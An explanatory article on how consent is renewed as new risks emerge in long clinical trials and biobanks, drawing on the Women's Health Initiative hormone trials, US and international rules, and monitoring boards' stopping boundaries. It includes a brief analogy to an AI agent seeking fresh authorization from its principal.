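# Re-consent and dynamic consent as risks emerge, in research and for AI agents

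## Consent in research that runs for months or years

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after someone has explained what matters to the decision. The explanation can cover only what is known at the time. Many studies run for years, and some reveal risks that nobody could have described at the start. Researchers then have to work out what they owe to people who have already agreed. They may send a letter or repeat the whole consent process. Some studies now give participants a website where they can follow the research and change their choices.

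In the 1990s, a woman could join the hormone trials of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of health after menopause, by agreeing to take a pill every day for eight to twelve years, with a clinic contact as often as every six months. If she still had her uterus, she would get either estrogen combined with progesterone or a placebo. The study's model consent form, *Hormone Replacement Therapy* (1998), lists fewer heart attacks and broken hips among the possible benefits of the hormones, and more breast cancer and blood clots among the possible risks. It also states that "we simply do not know" at present whether the benefits are greater than the risks.

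In the spring of 2000 she got a letter saying that the hormones might slightly raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, at least early on. Jacques Rossouw, who directed the trial, conceded to the New York Times that "we didn't tell them there might be an increased risk of heart disease", a remark that California Healthline's *Hormone Therapy* reprinted at the time. The consent form had listed heart health among the benefits, so part of her reason for joining had become a possible reason to leave.

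### Who knows what, and when

The trial was designed so that she would not know which pills she was taking. A computer assigned her at random to the hormones or to a placebo (an inactive pill), "like the flip of a coin" in the form's wording. This randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the pill, so researchers can attribute a later difference in health to the pill. Earlier research on hormones had mostly compared women who took them with women who did not, and according to the form, those two groups may have differed to begin with.

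Blinding means keeping one or more parties unaware of who is getting which treatment. In the hormone trials all the pills looked the same, and neither the women nor the clinic doctors and staff knew who was taking what. Blinding is meant to stop expectations from influencing what a participant reports or how a doctor treats her. If an emergency requires it, the doctor in charge can find out which treatment a single participant is getting.

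Blinding complicates consent because the people closest to the participant cannot see the pattern that would worry her. Suppose she has a heart attack in her second year. Her doctor doesn't know whether she is on hormones, and heart disease is the most common cause of death at her age, so nobody can tell from that one case whether the pill had anything to do with it. Somebody outside the clinic has to compare the two groups to find out.

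The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard for drug trials, sets out who is responsible for what. The **sponsor** is responsible for starting and managing the trial and arranging its funding. Sponsors are often drug companies, but here it was the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sponsor also gathers safety reports from all the clinics and passes on the important information. The **investigator** leads the trial at one clinic, is responsible for the consent discussions there and looks after the participants. Investigators know their own patients well but depend on the sponsor for most of what they know about patients at other clinics.

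The **ethics committee**, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, has to approve the study plan and consent materials before anyone enrols, and it reviews the trial again at intervals. It works largely from what the investigator and sponsor submit. The **monitoring board**, also called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or data monitoring committee (DMC), is an independent group that reviews interim results, the results accumulated while the trial is running, by treatment group. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor decides. The **participant** knows how she feels and what the others tell her about the rest of the trial.

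*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how this worked in practice. Statisticians who knew the treatment assignments prepared reports for the board twice a year. Some staff in the sponsor's project office were also unblinded, so the interim results were not fully closed off from the sponsor. In August 1998, another trial of the same hormones, in women who already had heart disease, raised the possibility of early harm to the heart, and the board's own interim comparisons suggested the same.

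The participants heard about the outside study and the findings from their own trial at different times. In February 1999, the Women's Health Initiative added a letter for participants' doctors to its *Model CC Printed Materials* (1994). The letter mentions a newsletter that would tell every woman in the hormone trials about the outside study. The investigators gave the women a warning based on their own trial only in 2000, after the board recommended it, and repeated the warning in 2001. Both times they gave no figures, did not reveal who was taking which pill, and added that the board recommended continuing.

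The trial's designers had assumed that differences in the first year or two would more likely come from chance than from the hormones, and an early imbalance can disappear as cases accumulate, so the delay was not necessarily concealment. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the board members' own account, describes several years of difficult deliberation over what to recommend. Still, for more than a year the board had grounds for concern about the women's hearts that the women did not have.

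The warning also went to everyone in the hormone trials, including those on placebo, so a woman reading it could not tell whether it applied to the pills she was taking.

### Consent as a process

The European Medicines Agency defines informed consent as a process, which the signed form documents. *Keys to improving the informed consent process in research*, which summarises a set of European guidelines, also describes consent as a process and criticises the habit of treating it as paperwork for obtaining a signature. On this view, the process starts when a potential participant first hears about the study and lasts until the study ends.

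Part of the case for re-consent is that participants learn new things and their circumstances change during a long trial. *The psychology of "cure"* draws on interviews about South African research into HIV cures, in which a trial may have to follow people for ten or fifteen years. One social scientist told the interviewers that a participant will have consented "back at some point a few years ago" and is then told new things in the middle of a long relationship with the researcher. A child whose parents agreed on her behalf may also come of age before the trial ends. A woman in the hormone trials might have a hysterectomy, after which the clinic would have to change or stop her pills.

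The stronger reason is the right to withdraw. A participant may stop taking the drug or leave the trial at any time, without penalty or explanation. The investigator may ask why and point out the value of staying, but may not pressure her. Stopping the drug is different from leaving the trial, though neither reverses the doses she has already taken. Someone who stops the drug can still come in for check-ups and let the researchers follow her health. This helps them because losing contact with participants can mean losing evidence of the trial's harms. For the same reason, researchers try, within the law, to keep the data they have already collected.

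The right to withdraw from a study does little for a participant who has no way of learning that she has a reason to leave. For her participation to stay voluntary in the sixth year, she needs to know the facts as they stand then, or at least those that bear on her choice. This is why the right to withdraw is paired with a duty to keep participants informed.

Continuing consent is usually routine. In *Clinicians' views and experiences of offering two alternative consent pathways*, a research midwife on a premature birth trial says that "it's every time you make contact you're reaffirming that somebody's still happy". Nobody signs anything. The participant turns up, the staff ask how she is getting on, and they treat her presence as consent. But she is consenting to the study as she understands it. When the woman in the hormone trial came to her clinic in 1999, she was agreeing to take a pill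 that, according to her consent form, might protect her heart.

### Telling people and asking them again

The letter of 2000 was a **notification**, which gave enrolled participants new information without repeating the whole consent process. Researchers often use "re-consent" loosely to cover both this and a full new consent process. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research, defines the term more narrowly in *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020). It reserves **re-consent** for a complete process in which someone already enrolled receives a new document that contains everything a consent form must contain and replaces the original. An information sheet, an addendum to the old form or a conversation recorded in the clinic's notes doesn't meet that definition, although each still gives the participant a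 chance to think again.

Re-consent in the hormone trial in 2000 would have required a revised form that marked the heart risk as new, and ethics committees would have had to approve it. Clinic staff would then have gone through the form with each woman, answered her questions and asked for a new signature. The practical difference between notification and re-consent is what happens when a woman does nothing. After a notification she stays in the trial, and SACHRP accepts that in some cases continued attendance may signify continuing consent. If she does not respond to a request for re-consent, the researchers do not have the agreement they asked for. The disclosure rules and the ethics committee's judgement determine how serious a finding must be before a notification is no longer enough.

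A signature does not by itself show whether a participant has consented again or only been notified. In June 2002 the sponsor's director wrote to the women in the combined-hormone trial and told them to stop taking their pills because the risks now exceeded the benefits (NHLBI, *Important Notice About Your Study Pills*, 2002). He asked each woman to sign and return a sheet, explaining, "We want to be sure that you have received this information." The signature therefore confirmed only that she had been notified. Women who had had a hysterectomy were in a separate trial of estrogen alone, which was to continue. Their letter opened with "We promised to let you know when there was new information" (NHLBI, 2002), and it gave them that information without asking them to sign a new consent form.

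### Trials and biobanks

According to the consent form for the hormone trials, the study would store some of each woman's blood for later tests, "including possible genetic studies", and would not report individual results to her or her doctor. Other researchers can now use data from the study in their own projects, including genetic data for some participants, according to the NHLBI's *Women's Health Initiative (WHI)* page. A woman who took her last study pill in 2002 may therefore still be contributing to research by people she doesn't know.

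Consent to a **biobank**, a store of samples and data for future studies, goes out of date differently from consent to a drug trial. In a drug trial, the risk is usually to the body. A biobank donor's physical involvement often ends once someone has drawn her blood, and later changes are usually in how researchers use the material or in the threat to her privacy. Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020), in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*, point out that data now move easily between settings, so material from one project can serve a quite different purpose. They add that anonymous data can become identifiable when someone combines them with other sources. A new dataset elsewhere may therefore be enough to raise a donor's risk, even if no one touches her or her sample.

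A biobank itself has no treatment groups for a monitoring board to compare, and often no regular visits where staff could give donors new information. The contrast with drug trials is not strict, because a trial can suffer a data breach, and genetic research on stored samples can produce a finding that matters to the health of donors or their relatives.

The two also differ in what staff can tell participants when asking for consent. Staff in the hormone trial could describe the pill, the dose and the visits, even if they could not yet say what the pill would do. A biobank's staff cannot describe a study that nobody has designed. Teare and colleagues recount that some scholars have doubted whether agreement to undefined future research can be informed at all.

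One response is **broad consent**, in which a donor consents once to a wide range of future research and agrees to let a governing body approve the later uses. **Dynamic consent** returns some of those decisions to the donor, who receives news through a digital platform and can change her choices there over time. The term dates from a 2008 project that wanted to let people switch consent on and off "as easily as turning on a tap". An ordinary electronic consent form does not qualify, because the person signing it still decides only once.

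People confuse these four terms partly because they describe different kinds of things. Notification and re-consent are steps researchers take when something has changed. Broad and dynamic consent are ways of setting up a study's consent at the start, and either step can be used with either of them. A biobank that relies on broad consent can notify its donors of a data breach, and may need their re-consent for a project outside the range they agreed to. Researchers can use a dynamic consent platform to send a notification, or to ask donors for a new decision about one project without changing their other choices. Continuing consent does not require a platform. The hormone trials used paper, post and clinic visits, and the women in them could leave at any time.

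The same question arises for an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. A principal may give an agent a standing mandate, which is permission to keep acting within some scope without asking each time. The principal bases that permission on what is known when giving it. If the agent's actions later prove to have effects the principal did not foresee, the old permission may no longer be enough, and the agent may need fresh authorization, which is a new decision by the principal to continue, change or end the mandate.

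## When a new finding calls for notice or fresh consent

Researchers can have several reasons for telling participants about a new finding, and the reason affects whether a letter is enough or the participant needs to make a new decision.

Suppose a woman is halfway through a two-year trial of a new arthritis drug. Her consent form listed a 1% risk of serious bleeding from the drug. Another trial of the same drug now shows that the risk is 2%, so about 20 of every 1,000 people who take it for two years would have a serious bleed because of it, rather than 10. In the same month, regulators approve a different drug that relieves arthritis better. Her trial continues with the same pill and visits.

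### Why researchers owe participants an update

On one view, consent covers only the specific thing a participant agreed to. If she agreed to take a drug with a 1% risk of bleeding and the risk turns out to be 2%, then on this view her consent doesn't cover the drug, and the researchers have to ask again.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, applies the same reasoning in its August 2023 guidance on informed consent, which discusses researchers who go back to a former participant's medical records. Her earlier consent covers filling gaps in data that the study plan already called for, but the researchers need new consent for information beyond what the plan and the consent form described. An extra biopsy or another year of visits would fall outside the old consent for the same reason.

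A doubled risk estimate is harder to explain this way. The drug carried a 2% risk from her first dose, but the researchers only found out later. If she consented to a risk of at most 1%, her consent never covered the drug, and the researchers lacked permission from the start, even though everyone acted in good faith. Many other trials would have the same problem, since researchers run them partly to learn the risks.

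One possible answer is that she agreed to the pill along with some uncertainty about it. FDA rules allow for this by requiring the consent form, when appropriate, to warn of risks that are "currently unforeseeable". But then the 2% may fall within what she accepted, and the researchers would have no reason to ask again. The better drug is even harder to fit into the scope account, because its approval doesn't change what the researchers are doing to her.

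On another account, she has to keep consenting throughout the study. *A Tale of Two Capacities*, which discusses research with children and with adults who may lose the ability to decide, calls this a basic principle. *Maintaining Informed Consent Validity during Lengthy Research Protocols*, by Prentice and colleagues, explains why by comparing a trial with a lease. A tenant who has forgotten the terms still owes the rent, whereas a trial participant is free to leave but can use that freedom only if she knows roughly what she is involved in. Her decision to stay is a check that the balance of risks and benefits is still in her favour. Both pieces of news affect that decision, since the doubled risk makes staying worse and the new drug makes leaving better.

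This account is incomplete, because forgetting can undermine consent as much as a new finding can. Prentice and colleagues cite evidence that people in trials often remember little about the risks or purpose, and that some are unsure whether they are in research at all. They therefore propose a short interview for riskier studies and for people whose memory or judgement may decline, with seven questions on topics such as the right to withdraw. If a participant couldn't answer, staff would explain again.

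The team tried the questions informally on 11 people with schizophrenia who were in trials. Eight staff members largely agreed on how to score the answers about withdrawal and risk, but their agreement was only fair for answers about the purpose of the research (kappa of 0.30 to 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So it may be hard to tell whether someone still understands enough to consent.

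According to Prentice and colleagues, David Wendler and Jonathan Rackoff argued in a 2002 paper on consent to continuing participation that a participant's initial consent stays valid unless something material changes in the study, her health or her personal situation. Prentice and colleagues agree, but add that losing track of the key facts can itself be such a change. A change in her health can matter even when nobody has learned anything new about the drug. For example, if her doctor finds a stomach ulcer, her risk of bleeding may be well above the figure on the consent form.

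Wendler and Rackoff also distinguished several forms of continuing consent, which Mueller and Instone summarise in *Beyond the informed consent procedure* (2008). In their version of re-consent, researchers present significant changes and an impartial witness documents the consent. Ongoing consent is a lighter process for minor changes. Researchers may also periodically invite participants to reflect on whether to stay, which is called reaffirmation. Withdrawal is called dissent.

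Candour is a separate reason to give notice, and it applies whether or not the old consent still holds. In *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017) distinguish seven functions of consent and argue that transparency can be valuable apart from any decision, because it helps people understand what they are part of and avoids deceiving them. If the researchers know about the 2% and let the woman keep believing 1%, they are misleading her even if she would have stayed anyway. Saying nothing about the new drug would also mislead her, though less obviously. Her consent form had to describe any alternative treatments that might suit her, so the researchers would be leaving her with a description they know is out of date.

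But candour doesn't require the researchers to ask her anything, so a clear letter would satisfy it. Candour also has no obvious limit, since there is always more to disclose.

Dickert and colleagues also distinguish control from authorization. A person has control if she can refuse, even if she understands little. Authorization is voluntary agreement from a competent person who has had a fair chance to be informed, and it does more to justify what the researcher then does to her. After the woman is sent a letter, she still has control because she can leave. But if nobody knows whether she opened it, it is doubtful that she has authorized another year of the drug.

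Of the three accounts, continuing consent best explains why both of her findings matter. The scope account gives the clearest reason for fresh consent when researchers want to add something, because she cannot have agreed to a biopsy that wasn't in the plan. A similar argument applies to someone who joined as a child and is now an adult, because only her parents consented. According to *A Tale of Two Capacities*, the traditional rule is that researchers should ask for her consent when she comes of age, although some have proposed notifying her and letting her opt out if the study has little contact with participants.

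Participants who have finished treatment have nothing further to consent to, and the FDA generally sees no need to inform them of new findings. It makes an exception for risks that may appear later, since a warning about these could still help participants look after their health.

### What the rules require

Trials like this one fall under two sets of US rules, the Common Rule for research that federal agencies conduct or fund and the FDA's rules for trials of the products it regulates. Both deal with new findings indirectly, through a promise in the consent form. Section 50.25(b)(5) of the FDA rules, in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, requires the form to state, when appropriate, that researchers will give participants "significant new findings" that may relate to their willingness to continue. Section 46.116(c)(5) of the Common Rule has almost the same wording.

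Read literally, these sections only require researchers to promise that they will tell participants about significant new findings. SACHRP, the US advisory committee, reads the Common Rule as also requiring them to keep that promise. The rule's record-keeping section supports this reading, because it requires institutions to retain the statements of significant new findings given to participants. The promise also gives a participant a simple claim that doesn't depend on any theory of consent, because the researchers said they would tell her and she joined on that understanding.

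The words "when appropriate" allow researchers to omit the promise in some cases. The FDA encourages them to include it when they know little about the risks, as in the first trial of a drug in humans.

Both of the woman's findings would probably count. The FDA's examples include a known harm that proves more frequent than the consent form stated, and a new alternative treatment. A list that HHS, the US health department, published with SACHRP's paper adds a data breach, lower expected benefits and a study drug that makes later treatments less effective. NIH's tip sheet for ethics committees, *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects*, adds a change of lead investigator.

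The guidance is less consistent about interim results. The FDA says they can be significant new findings "in some cases". NIH includes them among examples of information that may not affect a participant's willingness to continue, and notes that most trials keep them confidential until the end. This classification is odd, because a participant might care a great deal about interim results, and trials withhold them for reasons other than participants' lack of interest.

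Neither set of rules mentions re-consent or specifies how researchers should tell participants about a new finding. The test is whether the finding could affect a participant's decision to stay. The FDA therefore sees no need to tell current participants that the trial will enrol more people, and SACHRP gives the similar example of raising the upper age limit from 60 to 70. SACHRP adds that if the risk is low enough that researchers need not check whether people want to continue, they probably need not share the information either. This fits the continuing-consent account better than the candour account, which would give researchers a reason to share it anyway.

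International guidance is stricter. CIOMS, a body that publishes ethical guidelines for health research, says in Guideline 9 of its 2016 edition that researchers "must renew the informed consent of each participant" when new information could affect their willingness to continue, or when the study's conditions or procedures change substantively. The trigger is much the same in the US, but CIOMS would require the researchers to ask the woman for consent again because of the 2% risk, while the US rules would require them to tell her about it and let the ethics committee decide whether they also had to ask. *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a survey of such documents, also records a recommendation to renew consent periodically in long studies, even when there is no new information.

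EU Regulation 536/2014 requires approval for substantial modifications to a trial, which it defines as changes likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data. SACHRP notes that the regulation gives ethics committees no guidance on when to require re-consent, although the same paper later describes the "EU model" as one in which substantial modifications trigger it. The definition also fits some findings better than others, because it depends on a change to the trial. The approval of a rival drug does not by itself change anything in the woman's trial, so it may not count until the sponsor amends the study or its documents.

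In practice, much depends on each study's plan and its ethics committee. The protocol for a French study of head and neck cancer, *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of Circulating Tumor DNA*, calls for the ethics committee to review how researchers obtain new consent if an amendment makes it necessary.

Under the international trial standard ICH E6(R3), investigators must promptly give participants relevant new information and record whether they are willing to continue. Whether participants also need to re-consent is a separate judgement, which can depend on the stage of the trial. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, requires researchers to assess whether to continue, change or stop a study if the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits.

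In *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022), the US FDA proposed to bring its consent rules closer to the Common Rule, but the list of consent elements in force in June 2026 had not changed since 2011.

The Common Rule may change sooner. HHS has announced plans to exempt more low-risk studies and allow more flexibility over negligible changes to study plans. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, stressed in October that this was a statement of intent, not a rule in force, and that HHS had not published the wording of the exemptions. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), which is hostile to the plan, also describes it as a proposal still in preparation. If the exemptions go through, the promise about new findings might no longer protect people in the newly exempt studies, but a drug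 trial with a risk of serious bleeding is unlikely to be exempted.

### Matching the method to the finding

The US rules don't specify a method, so in 2020 SACHRP drew up a framework for choosing one, which NIH reissued in its tip sheet. The framework classifies findings by importance, urgency and the stage of the study.

A minor finding would probably not change anyone's willingness to take part. A significant one might, and a major one changes the overall balance of risks and benefits and is likely to affect willingness. A finding can also be not time-sensitive, time-sensitive, or urgent. Three levels of importance, three of urgency and four study stages make 36 combinations. The table, condensed from the version HHS published, covers only time-sensitive findings.

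| Stage of the study | Minor finding | Significant finding | Major finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet recruiting | Full consent form | Full consent form | Full consent form |
| Recruiting | Conversation, noted in the study record | Signed information sheet or addendum for current participants, full form for new ones | Full consent form |
| Recruitment closed, treatment continuing | Conversation, noted in the study record | Conversation, then a signed sheet or addendum | Conversation, then a signed sheet or addendum |
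| Treatment finished | Conversation, noted in the study record | Conversation, noted in the study record | Conversation, noted in the study record |

To use it for the arthritis trial, the ethics committee first has to decide how important the bleeding risk is. If the trial is blinded and half the participants are on placebo, the woman has an even chance of taking the drug, so her risk is lower than that of someone known to be taking it. Her chance of a bleed caused by the drug over the whole trial has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. She is halfway through, so if the risk builds up evenly, her remaining risk is about 0.5%.

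She might reasonably stay despite that if no other treatment were available, but even a small risk may not be worth taking once the better drug is on the market. The committee could therefore class each finding as significant on its own and the two together as major. It might miss their combined effect if it considered each amendment separately.

Suppose the committee looks only at the bleeding risk and calls it significant. While the trial is still recruiting, the woman gets an information sheet or addendum to sign, and a new participant gets a full consent form that includes the new figure. If the committee calls the finding major, she too goes through the full form, which is re-consent in SACHRP's strict sense. If recruitment has closed, she gets a conversation followed by a signed sheet or addendum, whether the finding is significant or major. If she has finished treatment, she gets only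 a conversation. For implants and other treatments that never really finish, SACHRP leaves the decision to the judgement of the study team and committee.

Urgency mostly affects the order of the steps. If the news is urgent and the trial is still recruiting, staff speak to the participant first, and she later signs the same document she would have signed otherwise. Time-sensitive news, however, comes with a conversation first only if recruitment has closed. It is hard to see why a current participant should have to wait for a document because the trial is still recruiting others.

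The committee also has to give precise instructions, because clinics do not agree on what "re-consent" means. According to the National Cancer Institute's *If consenting is an ongoing process, what does re-consenting mean?* (2023), the participant must sign the current form again, and telling her verbally does not count. The University of Rochester allows "verbal re-consent" in some circumstances. The University of Virginia's *Re-Consenting Requirements* sets written information and a signature as the standard. NIH therefore asks committees to specify the method, the deadline and which participants to inform, and warns that investigators may disagree about who counts as an "active" subject. According to the University of Kentucky's *Communicating New Information to Previously Enrolled Participants*, everyone in a blinded trial has to be told about a risk, even if it affects only the treatment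 group.

### Whether recruitment status should matter

Under SACHRP's framework, if a major finding emerges while the arthritis trial is still recruiting, the woman goes through a full consent form. If it emerges the week after recruitment closes, she signs a short addendum, even though she is taking the same pills, faces the same risk and has the same amount of time left.

The reason is probably convenience. A trial that is still recruiting needs a revised full form for new participants anyway, and using it for everyone saves the clinic from managing two versions. The committee evidently considered this, because the published table marks the cells where two versions would exist. Recruitment status can also be a rough guide to how much treatment remains, since people in a trial that is still enrolling will often have longer to go, but the clinic already knows how long each participant has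 left.

A better argument for the full form is that giving current participants less explanation than newcomers may seem unfair, but a shorter document can give them the same information about bleeding. A newcomer needs a complete explanation before accepting the 2% risk because they have never heard of the study, while someone already taking the drug has had most of it explained and mainly needs to know what is new.

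This assumes that current participants remember the rest, but the evidence Prentice and colleagues cite suggests that many do not. If forgetting is the reason to repeat the whole form, that reason is at least as strong after recruitment has closed, when people may have been in the trial for years. So recruitment status is a poor basis for deciding what a current participant receives. It would be better to consider her remaining treatment, her alternatives and how well she understands the study. NIH partly addresses this by asking committees to consider where participants are in the research, but it reprints the table unchanged.

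### The least burdensome method

SACHRP advises ethics committees to choose the least burdensome method that suits the circumstances. In *‘Re-Consent’ a Gray Area for IRBs*, Evans reports that Janet Freeman-Daily, a patient advocate on SACHRP who had been in a trial, argued for this at a 2019 meeting. She used to get 20 minutes with her expert doctor at a visit. If she had to spend 10 of them signing documents that made no difference to her, she said, "you're not respecting my time".

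Signing new consent forms had become almost routine in four hepatitis C trials where Mueller and Instone followed 19 participants, even though staff highlighted the changes and invited questions. Researchers amended the forms five times in one trial and three times in each of the others, and 17 of the 19 participants re-consented between one and four times. One new form disclosed the sponsor's payments to an investigator, and another announced that the trial would enrol more people. A nurse told one patient to expect "a lot" of amended forms, since big studies could have six or seven revisions. The University of Kentucky warns that overusing re-consent may make participants take the consent process less seriously.

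WCG's *Providing Research Participants with New Information* turns the principle into four methods, depending on the change. Staff can mention a small change, or send a letter if the participant will need something to refer to later. An addendum is for new safety information or a single new procedure, and full re-consent is for changes so extensive that staff must explain the study again. Under this scheme, the doubled bleeding risk would call for an addendum whether or not the trial was still recruiting, which is more sensible than SACHRP's table. But WCG is a commercial ethics board, and it counts work for sponsors and clinics as part of the burden, whereas SACHRP talks about the burden on participants. Participants may not prefer the method that saves the sponsor money.

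Lighter methods may also leave the woman less informed when she decides. Staff who pass on news in conversation usually have an interest in keeping people in the trial, and a line in the record may not show how they presented the risk. An addendum leaves better evidence of what she was told, but one that covers only bleeding may not remind her what the trial is for or that she can leave without losing her usual care. She needs to know both to judge whether the 2% risk is worth taking.

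Participants may also value being asked. Those in *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* described re-consent as a way to renew their cooperation with the researchers, and wanted consent to remain meaningful. They were responding to hypothetical changes in how researchers might use a biobank, so they were not weighing the request against time with a doctor. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015) reviewed policies on re-consent for biobanks and long-running studies in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* and found little clarity about what should trigger it. They argue for more communication between researchers and participants after the first consent, which they call "responsive autonomy".

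SACHRP saw no need for stricter regulation, partly because it had no evidence that participants were not receiving new information. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance because, according to the same paper, little is known about how clinics carry out a committee's requirements.

Much of this disagreement is about the length of the document, which matters less than whether researchers use it to ask the woman if she wants to continue. They could do that on a single page that also shows the 2% beside the old 1%, mentions the better drug, and reminds her that she may leave. The FDA's advice comes close to this: participants should sign and date an addendum when researchers use one to find out whether they are willing to stay. If she is asked only to confirm that she has received the information, as on the sheet used in the hormone trial in 2002, signing takes her just as long, but the researchers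 don't learn whether she wants to stay. For the bleeding risk, a page with that question is probably enough, as long as staff review the rest of the study with anyone who has lost track of it.

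## How monitoring boards look for harm in unfinished trials

In the arthritis example, news of the doubled bleeding risk came from another trial. If the same pattern had been emerging in the woman's own blinded trial, neither she nor her doctor could have seen it. A monitoring board could have, if the trial had one and enough people had bled for the difference to stand out from chance.

### Which trials have a board

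FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research that an ethics committee has allowed to go ahead without consent from every patient. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends a board if participants are at risk of serious illness or death. The FDA sees less value in one for a short trial, which may be over before the board can usefully meet. If the sponsor of a short trial still considers a board critical for safety, it can schedule pauses for the board to review the data, for example before raising the dose. Otherwise, it can use an independent monitor who works faster.

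This guidance is still a draft, and the FDA says it is not in effect. *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, the FDA drug centre's list of guidances added between January and 20 October 2026, does not include a final version. The agency's 2006 guidance stands until there is one. According to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance*, the device makers' association AdvaMed complained that the draft seems written for drugs and overlooks trials without a control group. The draft does mention such trials, but only briefly.

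NIH is stricter about the trials it supports. It requires a board for any multi-site trial whose treatment could put participants at risk (NIH, 1998). The University of Illinois Chicago takes this to mean mostly phase III trials, the large ones late in a drug's development (UIC, 2019). A phase I or II trial may also need a board if it is blinded, risky or run at several sites, or if it enrols vulnerable people. The investigator or NIH staff may monitor a small phase I trial. The National Institute of Nursing Research lets an investigator monitor a study alone if it has a single site, minimal risk and no vulnerable participants (NINR, 2026).

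The arthritis trial would therefore need a board if NIH funded it at several clinics, but a drug company could run the same trial without one and still comply with FDA regulations.

CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* reports that on 2 November 2026 NIH proposed widening its policy to require a monitoring plan for all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is not clinical trials. Comments are open until 6 January 2027. A plan does not have to include a board, so the change might not create many new boards.

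### From charter to recommendation

A board and the sponsor agree on a written charter, ideally before anyone enrols. The charter sets out what the board will review, how often it will meet, who may attend and what it may recommend. Settling this early makes it harder to bend the rules once results come in. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), founded by the FDA and Duke University, recommends a short charter in plain language that lets the board call extra meetings. CTTI's page is dated March 2025, but its bibliography stops in 2016, so the recommendations are probably older.

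The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the board's members. The FDA expects the board to include doctors who know the disease and a statistician who knows how to analyse accumulating data. It suggests adding an ethicist if the risks are unusually high, and CTTI thinks patient advocates can help some boards.

An NIH advisory group proposed formal boards in 1967 because it doubted that people who design and run a trial could judge its interim results objectively. Members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people with well-known strong views on the treatment. But a very strict definition of independence would rule out many of the people who know the field best. CTTI therefore accepts minor connections, such as having served on a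 board for one of the sponsor's other products years ago, if the member discloses them. Even so, members' independence is limited because the sponsor usually helps choose them and pays them.

Before each meeting, a statistician who is not on the board prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers the trial as a whole, including recruitment, dropouts and late data. The closed part compares deaths, other serious events and the effects of treatment between the groups. Some reports label the groups only as A and B, but the FDA still considers those data unblinded. That seems right, since a familiar side effect could easily reveal which group is taking the drug.

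The meeting is divided in the same way. Representatives of the sponsor and the investigators may attend the open session, then leave. In the closed session, the board members and the statistician review the comparison between groups. CTTI would let the board arrange an extra analysis or an unscheduled meeting without telling the sponsor, because the request itself might reveal that something looked wrong.

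Afterwards the board makes a recommendation to the sponsor and discloses as little of the interim data as it can. According to the FDA's draft, it can recommend that the sponsor:

- continue the trial unchanged
- tell current and future participants about a new risk by changing the consent form, and in some cases ask current participants to re-consent
- change who can join, if the risk seems concentrated in one group of patients
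- change the dose or schedule, or drop one of the treatments
- make a change that the study plan already provided for, such as enrolling more people
- suspend enrolment or treatment until a question is resolved
- stop the trial because of harm, clear benefit or futility (when the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end)

The board usually recommends continuing, and its report may be a single sentence. Its members may still have seen a worrying difference that was too small, or had appeared too early, to act on.

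When evidence comes from outside the trial, such as the bleeding result from the other arthritis trial, the board may recommend a letter to participants about it. But the FDA wants the sponsor or steering committee to propose any resulting change to the study plan, because they have not seen interim results that could influence the choice.

CTTI says a sponsor that rejects a board's recommendation should send its decision, its reasons and the board's written advice to regulators and ethics committees, who can then act independently. A sponsor that learns of an imminent danger to participants should make the necessary changes as quickly as possible, without waiting to discuss them with the FDA.

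### Why repeated looks produce false alarms

Suppose a drug has no effect on heart attacks. Chance will still usually put a few more heart attacks in one group than in the other. Statisticians express this gap as a z value, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. They conventionally call a result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 5% of trials of such a drug.

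The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a board looks at the data five times, at even intervals, and stops the trial as soon as z passes 1.96, the probability of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and it keeps rising as the board adds more.

Five tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for a board is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated.

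### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary is a stricter value that z must pass at each look before the board considers stopping the trial. Statisticians choose the values to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at about 5%. Three designs are common, and the figures below are for five evenly spaced looks.

The **Pocock boundary** is a z-score of 2.41 at every look. It makes stopping early fairly easy, but a trial that runs to the end also has to pass 2.41. A final z-score of 2.2, which would have been significant without the earlier looks, is therefore not significant.

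The **O'Brien-Fleming boundary** starts very high and falls with each look. At look k of five, it is 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Stopping at the first look is almost impossible, but the last test is nearly as easy to pass as an ordinary one.

The **Haybittle-Peto boundary** is a z-score of 3 at every look before the last, then about 1.96. It is easy to remember and use, but the overall false-alarm rate is slightly above 5% unless the statistician raises the final value a little.

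A hypothetical trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has two groups of equal size. The board plans to look at the data after every 40 heart attacks, up to 200. If the drug does nothing, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, and z is roughly the difference in heart attacks between the groups divided by the square root of the total. At the first look, one group has had 27 heart attacks and the other 13, so z is roughly (27 − 13)/√40 = 2.21.

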